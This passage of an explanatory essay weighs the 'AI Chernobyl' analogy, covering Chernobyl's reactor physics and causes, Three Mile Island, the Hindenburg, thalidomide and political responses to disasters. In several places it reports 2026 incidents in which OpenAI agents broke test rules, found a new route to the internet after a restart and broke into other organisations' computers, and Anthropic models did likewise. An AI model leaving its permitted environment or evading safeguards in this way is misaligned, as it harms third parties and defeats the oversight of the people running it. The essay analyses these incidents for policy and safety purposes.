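It also helps if people say in advance what would change their minds. Makrehchi proposes several tests of whether AI is following the path of earlier technologies. For example, he would expect audits and incident reports to reduce harm if AI is following that path, and harm to grow faster than oversight if it isn't. He would also see a break with the past if AI systems substantially improved their own training without human supervision. The tests lack exact thresholds, so people could still argue about the results, but the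 evidence could count for or against the comparison.

Makrehchi thinks AI continues the pattern of earlier upheavals but may also break from it. He notes that societies eventually absorbed all of them, from the printing press to nuclear weapons. That record is encouraging about upheavals of similar size, but less so about a disaster that nobody would survive, because the record couldn't include one.

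### Learning from an imperfect analogy

A comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ greatly. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology that depends on rare physical materials, while AI is general-purpose software, largely developed by private companies and hard to detect. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that researchers use nuclear history in several ways that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike.

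One use of analogy is to borrow concepts. Under mutual assured destruction during the Cold War, neither side would attack if the other could destroy it in return. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues adapted this idea into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it needs. A reader can understand this proposal, and see how it differs from the original, without believing that AI is much like nuclear weapons.

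Researchers also use nuclear history to learn what to avoid. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Ord concludes from this that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Some researchers conclude that countries will reject any AI agreement that locks in a rival's lead. Researchers also draw lessons from the differences between nuclear technology and AI. Inspectors can track nuclear material but would struggle to track software, so several researchers propose controlling the advanced chips that AI developers need.

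The boldest nuclear proposals make it easier to discuss bold ones for AI. In the 1940s, serious people suggested handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation. The idea failed, but researchers who want something similar for AI can point out that governments once considered it.

These uses are more helpful for making policy than for predicting accidents. The main exception is the borrowed concepts, such as "precursor" and "tight coupling", which come from the study of reactors and other industrial systems. They help describe what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 without implying that AI agents fail physically as reactors do. Hatz also included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. The 43 therefore exclude any researcher who studied the comparison and found nothing to recommend, so the review can show how people use the analogy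 but not how often it turns out to be useless.

Nuclear technology is only one of many possible sources of analogies for AI. Matthijs Maas, who applied Perrow's theory to AI in 2018, collected 55 of them in a 2023 literature review, including fire, the human brain, climate change and first contact with aliens. He warned that lawmakers who adopt an analogy without thinking about it may write rules that suit the analogy better than the technology. The choice also affects forecasts of accidents, because comparing AI to fire draws attention to how far it can spread, while comparing it to first contact draws attention to its goals.

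## How Chernobyl happened, and how far it resembles an AI accident

The disaster that the phrase "AI Chernobyl" refers to happened during a safety test. On 25 April 1986, the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine was due to shut down for maintenance. If the plant lost its outside electricity supply, the pumps that cooled the reactor would stop until the backup diesel generators started. Before the shutdown, engineers wanted to test whether the turbine, which would keep spinning for a while, could power the pumps during that gap, as Nuclear Engineering International explains.

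The safety advisers of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published their first account of how the accident happened, INSAG-1, in September 1986. They corrected it in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, which also contains the findings of a Soviet commission.

### From the test plan to the explosion

A reactor produces heat through a chain reaction, in which splitting a uranium atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type in which blocks of graphite slow the neutrons so they split uranium more easily. Water carries the heat away and absorbs some neutrons. Operators lower neutron-absorbing control rods into the core to slow the reaction and raise them to speed it up.

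At two in the afternoon the operators disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. But the grid still needed the plant's electricity, so they ran the reactor at half power for about 11 hours with the system disconnected. At 00:28 on 26 April, as they switched from one control system to another, the power collapsed to 30 megawatts of heat, about 1% of the maximum. The advisers blamed an operator for this in 1986, but by 1992 they considered the cause uncertain.

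After the drop in power, xenon-135 made the reactor hard to revive. This gas forms as fission products decay, and it absorbs neutrons very strongly. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. After power falls, xenon keeps forming for hours, but there are too few neutrons to destroy it, so it builds up and suppresses the reaction. To overcome the xenon, the operators raised almost all the control rods out of the core. Even then they reached only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700, so they changed the plan on the spot and went ahead.

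The operators could not see clearly what the reactor was doing. At such low power they had to rely on detectors outside the core, which were all at mid-height and couldn't show that the top and bottom halves had begun to behave almost like two separate reactors. An operator in this position might have to make as many as 1,000 adjustments an hour, largely by intuition.

The test began at 01:23:04, when the operators shut off the steam to the turbine. Four of the eight cooling pumps drew their electricity from the turbine, so they slowed down with it. Less water flowed through the core, and more of it boiled. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Within seconds the power surged to an estimated 100 times the maximum and fuel channels burst. The space around the core could withstand the steam from two burst channels, but many more had burst, and their steam lifted the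 reactor's 2,000-tonne cover, tearing the remaining channels apart. The explosion and the graphite fire that followed spread radioactive material over much of Europe.

### Why the emergency shutdown made things worse

Engineers describe a chain reaction by a number *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. When *k* is exactly 1, the power is steady. Even a tiny excess matters, because one generation of neutrons follows another so quickly. If *k* were 1.005, each generation took a thousandth of a second, and all the neutrons appeared at once, the power would grow in one second by a factor of

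1.005¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 147.

No operator could control that. In a real reactor, roughly 0.5% of the neutrons appear seconds late, and a reaction only slightly above *k* = 1 depends on them to grow, so it grows slowly. Engineers call this late share β. They measure how far the reaction is from steady by its reactivity, (*k* − 1)/*k*. While reactivity stays below β, people and machines have time to respond. Above β, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and the power can multiply many times in a second.

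In an RBMK, boiling adds reactivity, because steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water while the graphite continues to slow them. Engineers call the effect of steam bubbles, or "voids", on reactivity the void coefficient, and at Chernobyl it was positive. In an RBMK with well-used fuel, turning all the water to steam would add four to five times β, the fraction of fission neutrons that are released with a delay. In American water-cooled reactors, the water itself slows the neutrons, so boiling weakens the reaction.

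The fuel usually keeps this in check, because uranium absorbs more neutrons as it gets hotter. Suppose, using invented numbers, a small rise in power makes enough steam to add 3 units of reactivity, while the hotter fuel removes 4. The net effect is −1, and the power falls back. But an RBMK becomes more sensitive to steam when its control rods are out of the core. If the steam adds 6 units instead of 3, the net effect is +2, and the power keeps climbing. On the night of the test, the net effect was positive.

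The shutdown rods then added more reactivity. Below the absorbing part of each rod hung a length of graphite, which kept water from filling the rod's space when it was raised. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod descended, the graphite first displaced this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. The rods took 18 seconds to travel the full height of the core, so they needed about three seconds to displace the water. Engineers call this fault "positive scram", where "scram" means an emergency shutdown.

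The danger depended on how many rods were already in the core. Operators measured this by the operating reactivity margin, which expressed the absorption still in place as an equivalent number of standard rods. After the accident, researchers worked out what a shutdown would do at different margins.

| Margin | Effect of pressing the shutdown button |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strongly slows the reaction |
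| About 15 rods, the operators' lower limit | Removes less than β in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Speeds up the reaction for the first eight seconds |

The advisers thought the shutdown was probably decisive, but said nobody knew for certain what started the surge. A failed pump or a burst fuel channel could have caused an almost identical accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison for it, disputed part of their account. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected the common assumption that the high flow had made the water start boiling at the very bottom of the core.

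It is unreasonable to expect anyone to have predicted an accident sequence in full if experts still disagree about parts of it years later. But an engineer in 1985 didn't need to predict the sequence to see how to make an RBMK safer. Several different faults could have made the reactor run away, and they all depended on its positive void coefficient, so correcting that would have reduced the danger from each of them.

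### Who knew about the danger

In 1975, an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, indicated that a local rise in reactivity could damage a reactor of this design. The accident damaged confidence in the design only in hindsight, and some experts consider it a precursor of Chernobyl. Chernobyl's operators never learned what had happened or why. A fuel failure in Chernobyl's own first reactor in 1982 also exposed weaknesses. Officials made very limited changes, at most, in response to the two accidents.

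The warning about the rods was much more specific. In late 1983, engineers starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina, in Lithuania, discovered positive scram by experiment. According to the Soviet commission, engineers also found it that winter while starting up Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which exploded less than two and a half years later.

The RBMK's chief design engineer told the other plants about the fault. He said he would change the design and restrict how far operators could raise the rods, but he did neither. The scientific institute responsible for the reactor called the fault extremely dangerous and thought it likely that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". Engineers proposed removing the water from beneath the rods, a change that might have prevented the accident. Those involved knew the mechanism, but most apparently dismissed the sequence of events because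 they believed the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur.

The operators could have avoided those conditions, but they didn't know why they needed to. They thought the margin was there to help them keep the power even across the core, and nobody had told them a low margin made the reactor unstable. They also couldn't easily check the margin, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

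Nobody independent could object, because until 1984 the body that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for designing the reactor. The reactor broke several Soviet safety rules, but its designers didn't list the violations in their safety report, even though the rules required it. Because the violations weren't officially acknowledged, nobody planned precautions to compensate for them.

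### How the explanation changed

Soviet officials at first blamed the operators. Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Blame Rushed Testing at Chernobyl* (1986) describes an official summary in which operators ignored rules and clear signs of trouble as they hurried to finish the test. A delegation of 28 specialists led by the chemist Valery Legasov presented the full report in Vienna that August. The report admitted some design faults, and Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called it "very frank". But the delegation said nothing about the rods, and the IAEA's advisers found its explanation plausible and did not look for another.

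Western analysts uncovered the omission when some of them couldn't reproduce the published surge in power from the steam alone. They looked for something that could have added to the surge and suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the fault in 1987. By 1992 the advisers had changed their minds about several of the operators' supposed offences.

| What the operators did | The advisers' view in 1986 | The advisers' view in 1992 |
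|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | The rules forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Disconnected the emergency cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, and it did not affect the accident |
| Blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | The shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
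| Let the margin fall too low | A violation | A violation, and far more dangerous than the operators knew |

The advisers still thought that changing the test on the spot was reprehensible, and that any responsible crew should have known not to raise nearly all the rods. But they now put more weight on the reactor's design and on safety culture, their term for the habits and priorities that lead everyone to put safety first. They found it lacking among designers and regulators as well as at the plant. Psychologists who studied Chernobyl's staff found them no better or worse than staff elsewhere, so the disaster probably wasn't caused by unusually bad operators.

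The changes Soviet engineers made to the reactors after the accident also fit the later explanation better, even though officials were blaming the operators at the time. The engineers added fixed absorbers and used richer fuel to reduce the effect of steam, redesigned the rods, and cut the time to insert them from 18 seconds to 12. They also installed 24 fast rods that could take effect within 2.5 seconds, put a display of the margin in the control room, and set a minimum of 700 megawatts for steady operation.

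Someone who read only INSAG-1 could conclude that nuclear plants need better-disciplined operators, and that countries which already have them are fairly safe. Western nuclear companies had reason to like this conclusion. According to Nuclear Engineering International, their spokesmen stressed the differences between the RBMK and their own reactors, and also endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. A reader of INSAG-7 would instead ask what the designers had found out, whether they had told the operators, and who was checking their work.

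Investigators of AI accidents face the same choice. If an agent damages a stranger's computers, they can focus on the employee who left a connection open or on the developer who trained an agent that would use it. Early accounts of AI incidents also come mostly from the companies involved, as the first account of Chernobyl came from the Soviet government. The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was much better, though it still relied on OpenAI's data.

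### Differences between a reactor and an AI system

A comparison with Chernobyl has to survive several differences between an exploding reactor and software that does harm.

| | Chernobyl | A possible AI accident |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Known physics explains how the power could surge | Developers often can't explain why a model acted as it did |
| Place | One reactor at one site | Copies of one model work for many organisations at once |
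| Detection | Instruments measured the fallout | Stolen data or altered records may leave no obvious trace |
| Correction | One government controlled every reactor of the type | Many companies run AI models, and anyone can run a downloaded one |
| Opposition | The reactor had no goal | An agent may look for a way past a safeguard, and so may a criminal who uses it |

The last difference probably matters most for prediction. A reactor does not search for another way to explode after engineers remove the water from beneath its rods, but OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet the day after the company restarted the tests. A list of past faults is therefore a better guide to what a repaired reactor will do than to what an agent will do.

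More than a dozen other RBMK reactors shared Chernobyl's faults in April 1986, but those faults could cause an explosion only under certain conditions, which arose in just one reactor that night. By contrast, a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause harm wherever customers give the model the same kind of task or an attacker sends it the same input. The harm in each place might be small, such as a slightly wrong payment, so people who expect an accident to destroy a single building may overlook it even if it happens ten thousand times.

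Fallout is easy to detect. Staff at a Swedish nuclear plant measured it two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. But Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins at three organisations only when it searched old records. If an AI caused a blackout, people would notice the blackout at once but might not know what caused it. Chernobyl's long-term effects are hard to measure too. Estimates of the eventual deaths from cancer run from thousands to tens of thousands, because doctors can't tell a cancer caused by the fallout from any other.

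Some of the differences make an AI accident less dangerous. A company can switch off the models on its own servers in minutes, and a bank can restore its records from a backup. At Chernobyl, nobody could switch off the fire, and land near the plant has stayed contaminated for decades. The comparison can therefore make people worry too much about dangers such as a single explosion with permanent effects, and too little about harm that spreads unnoticed through many organisations.

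### Where the resemblance is real

The strongest similarity is that safety information did not reach the people who needed it. Chernobyl's operators didn't know what the designers knew about the control rods. At OpenAI, the responders knew about the agents' message board, but senior staff didn't grasp its importance. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. The RBMK's chief design engineer had written to the plants, and OpenAI's responders presumably had no wish to mislead their managers.

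The Soviet commission found that officials had learned of several design faults by early June 1986 and left them out of the papers they presented in Vienna. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of similar deliberate withholding, but no court has yet tested the claim.

Both accidents also happened during tests for which staff had switched off safeguards. Chernobyl's operators disconnected the emergency cooling, and OpenAI turned off its models' usual safety filters. The analogy is weak, though, because the advisers concluded that the cooling system made no difference to the explosion. They treated the long disconnection only as a sign of a careless attitude. The operators gave up the safeguard that did matter, the control rods, to keep a failing test going. OpenAI's closest equivalent was to continue its test after the June alarm, when its staff also had good reason to stop and think because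 they already knew that the agents were breaking the rules.

The evidence of schedule pressure is much better for Chernobyl than for the OpenAI run. The grid's demand for electricity delayed the test into the night, Soviet officials said that the operators rushed it, and the advisers wrote that the regulator was too weak to resist pressure for production. AI companies do compete to release models, but OpenAI's staff may have let the run continue because they misjudged the danger rather than because they were in a hurry.

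### Chernobyl as a failure of organisation

Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) use Chernobyl as an example of how an organisation can cause a catastrophe without anyone intending it. INSAG-7 supports this comparison well because it traces the accident to designers, managers and regulators, and an AI company either has people in these roles or is less safe without them. The comparison doesn't depend on the physics of the reactor or on commercial competition. The Soviet ministry had no rivals to beat, so an AI company would not become safe just because it stopped racing.

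The argument is much less useful for predicting the form of an accident. The advisers assumed that Chernobyl's practices were typical of Soviet plants, yet other plants with the same type of reactor, the same regulator and presumably the same habits did not explode. Poor safety culture made an explosion more likely but did not determine where it would happen or what would set it off. An investigator who looked just as hard at a plant with a clean record would probably also find forgotten warnings and broken rules. A regulator who finds such problems at an AI company can conclude that an accident there is more likely, but cannot tell whether it would involve a hospital or a bank.

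### Whether AI developers understand less than the reactor's designers did

Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems less well than the engineers at Chernobyl, who at least knew how a chain reaction works. This seems right about general theory. Soviet physicists could explain xenon, calculate β and measure the void coefficient, and after the accident they could say which changes would make the reactor safer and why. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a new round of training will do to a model. Betley's team, for example, had no theory that predicted emergent misalignment.

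But the designers understood their reactor less well than this suggests. They stated in the design documents that the void coefficient was negative, though measurements from 1973 onwards showed that it became strongly positive as the fuel aged. They expected the reactor to shut itself down if it lost all its water, but its power would have risen uncontrollably. They had not calculated these effects below half power, where the accident happened. Adequate computer models became available only shortly before the explosion. Positive scram was discovered in an experiment, as emergent misalignment was.

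Better understanding might not have prevented the accident either. Some people understood the fault in the rods and had proposed a repair, and the accident happened because nobody carried it out. Chernobyl is therefore stronger evidence for acting on what is known than for developing deep theory. Yudkowsky can fairly answer that AI developers may fail in both ways, since a company that doesn't understand its model has no means of finding the faults it needs to repair.

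His comparison also leaves out how much harm the technology can do. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and it did far less damage than a reactor whose physics was well known. The more harm a system could do if people are wrong about it, the more alarming it is that they don't understand it. People disagree about how much harm AI could do, and the example of the engineers at Chernobyl doesn't help settle that.

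### From Three Mile Island to Chernobyl

Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* reports that Hinton likened the attack on Hugging Face to the accident at Three Mile Island and predicted that AI's Chernobyl was still to come. 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* reports that he made the same comparison in his interview with Kennedy.

Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* explains that Hinton was comparing the scale of an AI crisis with that of Chernobyl, not predicting a nuclear accident. Even the scales match only loosely, since Chernobyl drove more than 300,000 people from their homes, many for good, whereas Hinton thinks people could recover from a week without banks.

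Three Mile Island gave people very little reason to expect Chernobyl in particular, although the order of the two accidents makes his forecast of a small accident followed by a great one more persuasive. The American reactor lost its cooling water after its chain reaction had stopped, and leftover heat melted the fuel. At Chernobyl, the chain reaction grew out of control. Loss of water would weaken the reaction in the American design but could strengthen it in the Soviet design, the RBMK. The European Nuclear Society notes that the RBMK was never built outside the Soviet Union and could not have been licensed elsewhere. An engineer preparing for another Three Mile Island would have taught operators to leave the emergency water running, which would not have stopped the surge at Chernobyl.

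Three Mile Island did give people reason to expect more accidents of some kind. If about 300 reactors were running worldwide, on average, during the seven years between that accident and Chernobyl, they ran for a total of 2,100 reactor-years. Rasmussen had estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, which implies about a 10% chance of at least one melt in that period. O'Reilly later calculated a rate of one per 1,300 from the full record, which implies a chance of about 80%. A forecaster in 1979 didn't have O'Reilly's figure, but could sensibly have raised Rasmussen's estimate some way towards it. However, most core melts release far less radioactive material than Chernobyl did, so a high chance of another melt didn't imply a high chance of a disaster on that scale.

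The American accident also exposed failures that could occur at reactors elsewhere. Operators lacked training, instruments were confusing, and warnings from earlier incidents got lost. The IAEA's director general wrote in his foreword to INSAG-7 that the Soviet Union had not acted on these lessons. Someone who knew that in 1985 could have correctly said that poor training and forgotten warnings put Soviet plants at risk, without being able to describe the explosion.

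People pair Three Mile Island in 1979 with Chernobyl in 1986 because they know the second accident followed the first. The picture also changes if we start earlier or consider only American reactors. In 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in England, caught fire and released far more radioactive iodine than Three Mile Island did. Anyone who then predicted a much larger reactor accident within a year or so would have been wrong, because Chernobyl came 29 years later. No American power reactor has had a worse accident than Three Mile Island in the 47 years since.

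A better nuclear precedent for Hinton's argument is the Leningrad accident of 1975, which involved the same type of reactor as Chernobyl and some of the same physics. The attack on Hugging Face may be closer to that kind of precedent. If an AI agent ever causes a blackout, it will probably have left the place where it was supposed to work, found a password or a software flaw, and entered another organisation's computers. OpenAI's agents did all of this in July 2026, so we can learn more about Hinton's blackout from the attack than anyone could have learned about Chernobyl from Three Mile Island. But the agents took only the early steps, and didn't reach the equipment that controls a power grid, defeat its backups or keep the supply off for days. If criminals directed an AI model to cause the blackout, even fewer of the steps would be the same.

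The history of nuclear power does not help predict when a catastrophic AI accident might happen. Seven years passed between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, while Hinton allows about 17 months between the attack on Hugging Face and the end of 2027. He may be right to expect AI to move faster than nuclear power did, but the evidence must come from how quickly agents are improving at the steps they have not yet managed.

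## Whether a disaster would lead governments to act

People who warn of an "AI Chernobyl" often predict how the public and politicians will react but say little about the accident itself. Some expect a disaster to force governments to regulate AI, while others expect it to make people give up on the technology.

### Two predictions about the reaction

The first prediction is best known from a story told by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that he said in New Delhi that the head of one AI company had told him "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. Russell repeated the story on a podcast. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* quotes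 his explanation that the executive expects no government action before such a disaster, and fears that the alternative is "a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe". The executive is anonymous and the story is second-hand, so readers can't ask what evidence supports the view.

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, made the second prediction in a Guardian interview in February 2026. "The Hindenburg disaster destroyed global interest in airships," he said, and a similar moment "is a real risk for AI" (quoted in Futurism). He thinks commercial pressure makes a major failure more likely, according to RNZ (2026). Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* reports that Russell made the same prediction at a conference in Singapore. He said that after a Chernobyl-scale disaster people would say "shut it down", and that trillions of dollars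 of investment would be wasted.

An AI company could survive strict regulation but not a shutdown. Some countries could respond to a disaster with strict regulation and others with a shutdown, as happened with nuclear power after Chernobyl.

### Nuclear power after the accidents

American orders for nuclear reactors had fallen by 95% before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. This is evidence against the claim in Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* that public backlash after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed the nuclear industry. Electricity companies ordered 41 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974, four in 1975 and only two in 1978. Demand for electricity had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates had risen, and reactors were costing far more than planned. The companies eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974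 and 1978.

American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost thirty years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident may have helped to prevent a recovery in orders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stopped licensing new reactors for about a year and added many safety requirements, which affected plants already under construction. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared American reactors finished before and after the accident. The later ones had a median construction cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build. Costs had already been climbing for years by 1979, though, so the accident can explain only part of the difference.

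After Chernobyl, governments agreed on how to respond to nuclear accidents much faster than they agreed on reactor safety. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, they opened two treaties for signature. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across its borders, and the other sets out how countries request and offer help. Diplomats could draft them over a summer partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects. Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994. It obliges countries to report on their plants and answer one another's questions, but sets no penalty for running an unsafe plant.

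After the Chernobyl accident, Italy went furthest toward abandoning nuclear power. In a referendum in November 1987, between 72% and 81% of voters took the anti-nuclear side on three fairly technical questions, such as who could choose the sites for plants. Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. France, Japan and South Korea kept building. Soviet engineers finished another reactor of the Chernobyl type at Smolensk in 1990, and the last reactor at Chernobyl itself ran until December 2000.

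Economists have tried to separate the effects of nuclear accidents on the industry from those of other events. Zsuzsanna Csereklyei (2014) found that Chernobyl reduced the number of reactors that countries began to build worldwide, but Three Mile Island did not. In some regions, Chernobyl's effect wore off after ten to thirty years. Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang (2024) also found that Chernobyl slowed the growth of nuclear power, mostly in democracies. They estimated that the extra air pollution from fossil fuels led to the loss of about 318 million years of life worldwide.

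That estimate depends on how many reactors countries would have built without the accident, which nobody can observe. Construction starts had peaked ten years before the accident, and the price of oil collapsed in 1986, making nuclear power less attractive. The contrast between democracies and other countries is better evidence, because cheap oil was available to both. Chernobyl probably slowed the growth of nuclear power, but it didn't end its use or lead to strong international rules.

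### The *Hindenburg*

The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937. The fire killed 35 of the 97 people on board and a member of the ground crew, and it immediately ended passenger flights in hydrogen airships. But most countries had already given up on large airships. Britain abandoned them after the R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people. The US Navy lost the *Akron* in 1933, with 73 deaths, and the *Macon* in 1935.

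Airships also faced growing competition from aeroplanes. Pan American Airways began carrying passengers across the Pacific in 1936 and across the Atlantic in 1939. Its Atlantic flights took about a day, whereas the *Hindenburg* usually needed two or three. Germany remained interested in airships for a while after the disaster, finishing a sister ship in 1938 and hoping to fill it with American helium, which doesn't burn. But the United States refused to sell the gas after Germany annexed Austria.

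Wooldridge therefore overstates the fire's role in ending airship travel. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended a technology that already had few supporters and a better competitor. AI has many supporters, and a bank that stopped using it would have to go back to older software and more staff. A disaster might still lead one country to ban some uses of AI, but the *Hindenburg* is poor evidence that people everywhere would abandon it.

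### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is a much better example for the view that a disaster would change the law. A West German company began selling the sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. About 10,000 children were born with severe defects, often with shortened or missing limbs. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety, but its American distributor had already given samples to more than a thousand doctors.

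Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, and by the summer of 1962 his colleagues had weakened his bill. On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, off the American market. Congress then unanimously passed a stronger bill, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the article.

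The 1962 law mostly addressed a different problem from the one that had frightened the public. Its best-known provision requires companies to prove that a new drug works, which would not have stopped thalidomide, an effective sedative. Kelsey had held thalidomide back using a 1938 law that already required evidence of safety. Congress passed that law after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and it too had been under discussion for years by then. In both cases the disaster gave politicians a reason to pass a bill that somebody had already written.

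### What strong responses had in common

The public could see thalidomide's victims in photographs, doctors had identified the cause, an agency existed to enforce a new law, and a bill was ready to pass. Similar conditions helped the two treaties that quickly followed Chernobyl. Everyone knew where the fallout came from and that the Soviet government had kept quiet about it, and the draft rules already existed. Governments had no comparable draft on reactor safety that they were willing to accept. Three Mile Island had an identifiable cause and an agency in charge, but no visible victims, and much of the response came from that agency and from the industry, which set up its own inspection body within a year. The crash of the airship *Akron* killed twice as many people as the *Hindenburg* disaster but is much less famous, probably because it happened at sea at night, whereas newsreel cameras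 filmed the *Hindenburg* burning.

Famous cases like these make it too easy to find a pattern, so it helps to look at a study that also counted events that drew no response. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2020) found that a mass shooting in an American state increased the number of gun bills introduced there over the following year by 15%. In states with Republican legislatures, a shooting increased the number of new laws loosening gun controls by 75%, while in states with Democratic legislatures it had no significant effect on the laws that passed. The victims were visible and the cause was clear, but legislators' responses depended on their existing beliefs. A disaster could similarly lead one government to restrict AI and another to spend more on AI defences.

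### Which AI accidents would have these features

The reaction to an AI accident would probably depend on its form. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman reports that Russell's examples of an AI Chernobyl are an attack that cuts off a national power grid or freezes a country's banks for weeks, and an engineered pathogen. The table compares these with two quieter accidents.

| Accident | Would people see the victims? | Would the cause be clear? | Is a remedy or agency ready? |
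|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents cut off a country's electricity | Everyone would notice the blackout, but most deaths would be scattered among patients and people without medicine | Not at first, because investigators would have to trace the agents | Energy regulators exist, and Congress has a kill-switch bill |
| Someone uses AI to help engineer a virus | Yes | Perhaps never, since scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from | Health agencies could fight the disease but not recall a downloaded model |
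| One model makes small prescribing errors in 1,000 hospitals | Few families would know that an error had killed someone | Only after somebody compared records from many hospitals | Medical regulators could withdraw the product |
| Agents corrupt a large bank's records | Yes, though they would lose money rather than their lives | Probably, if the bank's logs survived | Banking regulators exist |

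A third AI accident could kill more people than the first and still prompt a weaker government response. The Progressive (2026) argues against waiting for a disaster because an AI catastrophe, unlike an oil spill, "might not announce itself" until it is too late.

An existing agency makes a response more likely, but it also influences what the response covers. After the fourth accident, banking regulators would probably write rules for banks. Those rules would not restrain a developer whose agents later attacked a water company. Some governments have broader plans. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

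AI companies seem to understand the value of having a remedy ready. The private exercises that Curi described in October 2026 cover a public and political revolt as well as the disaster itself, and much of the planning consists of educating members of Congress. Executives know that regulation can't pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. The planners expect Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly. They also expect obstacles, including a Congress that doesn't understand the technology, an economy that depends on AI spending, and models that people have already downloaded. One Democratic aide was more hopeful and pointed out that the parties had cooperated during COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis.

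This preparation could produce better laws, because the companies know how their systems work, but it could also produce laws that suit the companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, who accuses technology firms of publicly asking for rules while paying lobbyists to oppose them. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly.

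### The response to the incidents of 2026

The agent break-ins of 2026 tested the first prediction on a small scale. The companies responded first. OpenAI paused training twice between July and late September, according to Parekh (2026), in *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*. Such pauses are more than symbolic because they delay a company's work and cost it money, but the company decides when they end.

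Politicians reacted with strong language and new bills. In September, Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for the kill switch, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* describes a ban on superintelligence proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar and a similar bill introduced by the British MP Alex Sobel, but found little indication that governments were preparing to act together. Both the break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in the same week contributed to the alarm.

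The White House chose voluntary commitments over regulation. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes it as a promise to "self-police". One reason for the reluctance to regulate is that slowing American companies could give China an advantage, as Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) points out. Another may be that Trump doesn't accept the warnings. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that Russell said he was disappointed that the president considered the whole story about AI risk a hoax.

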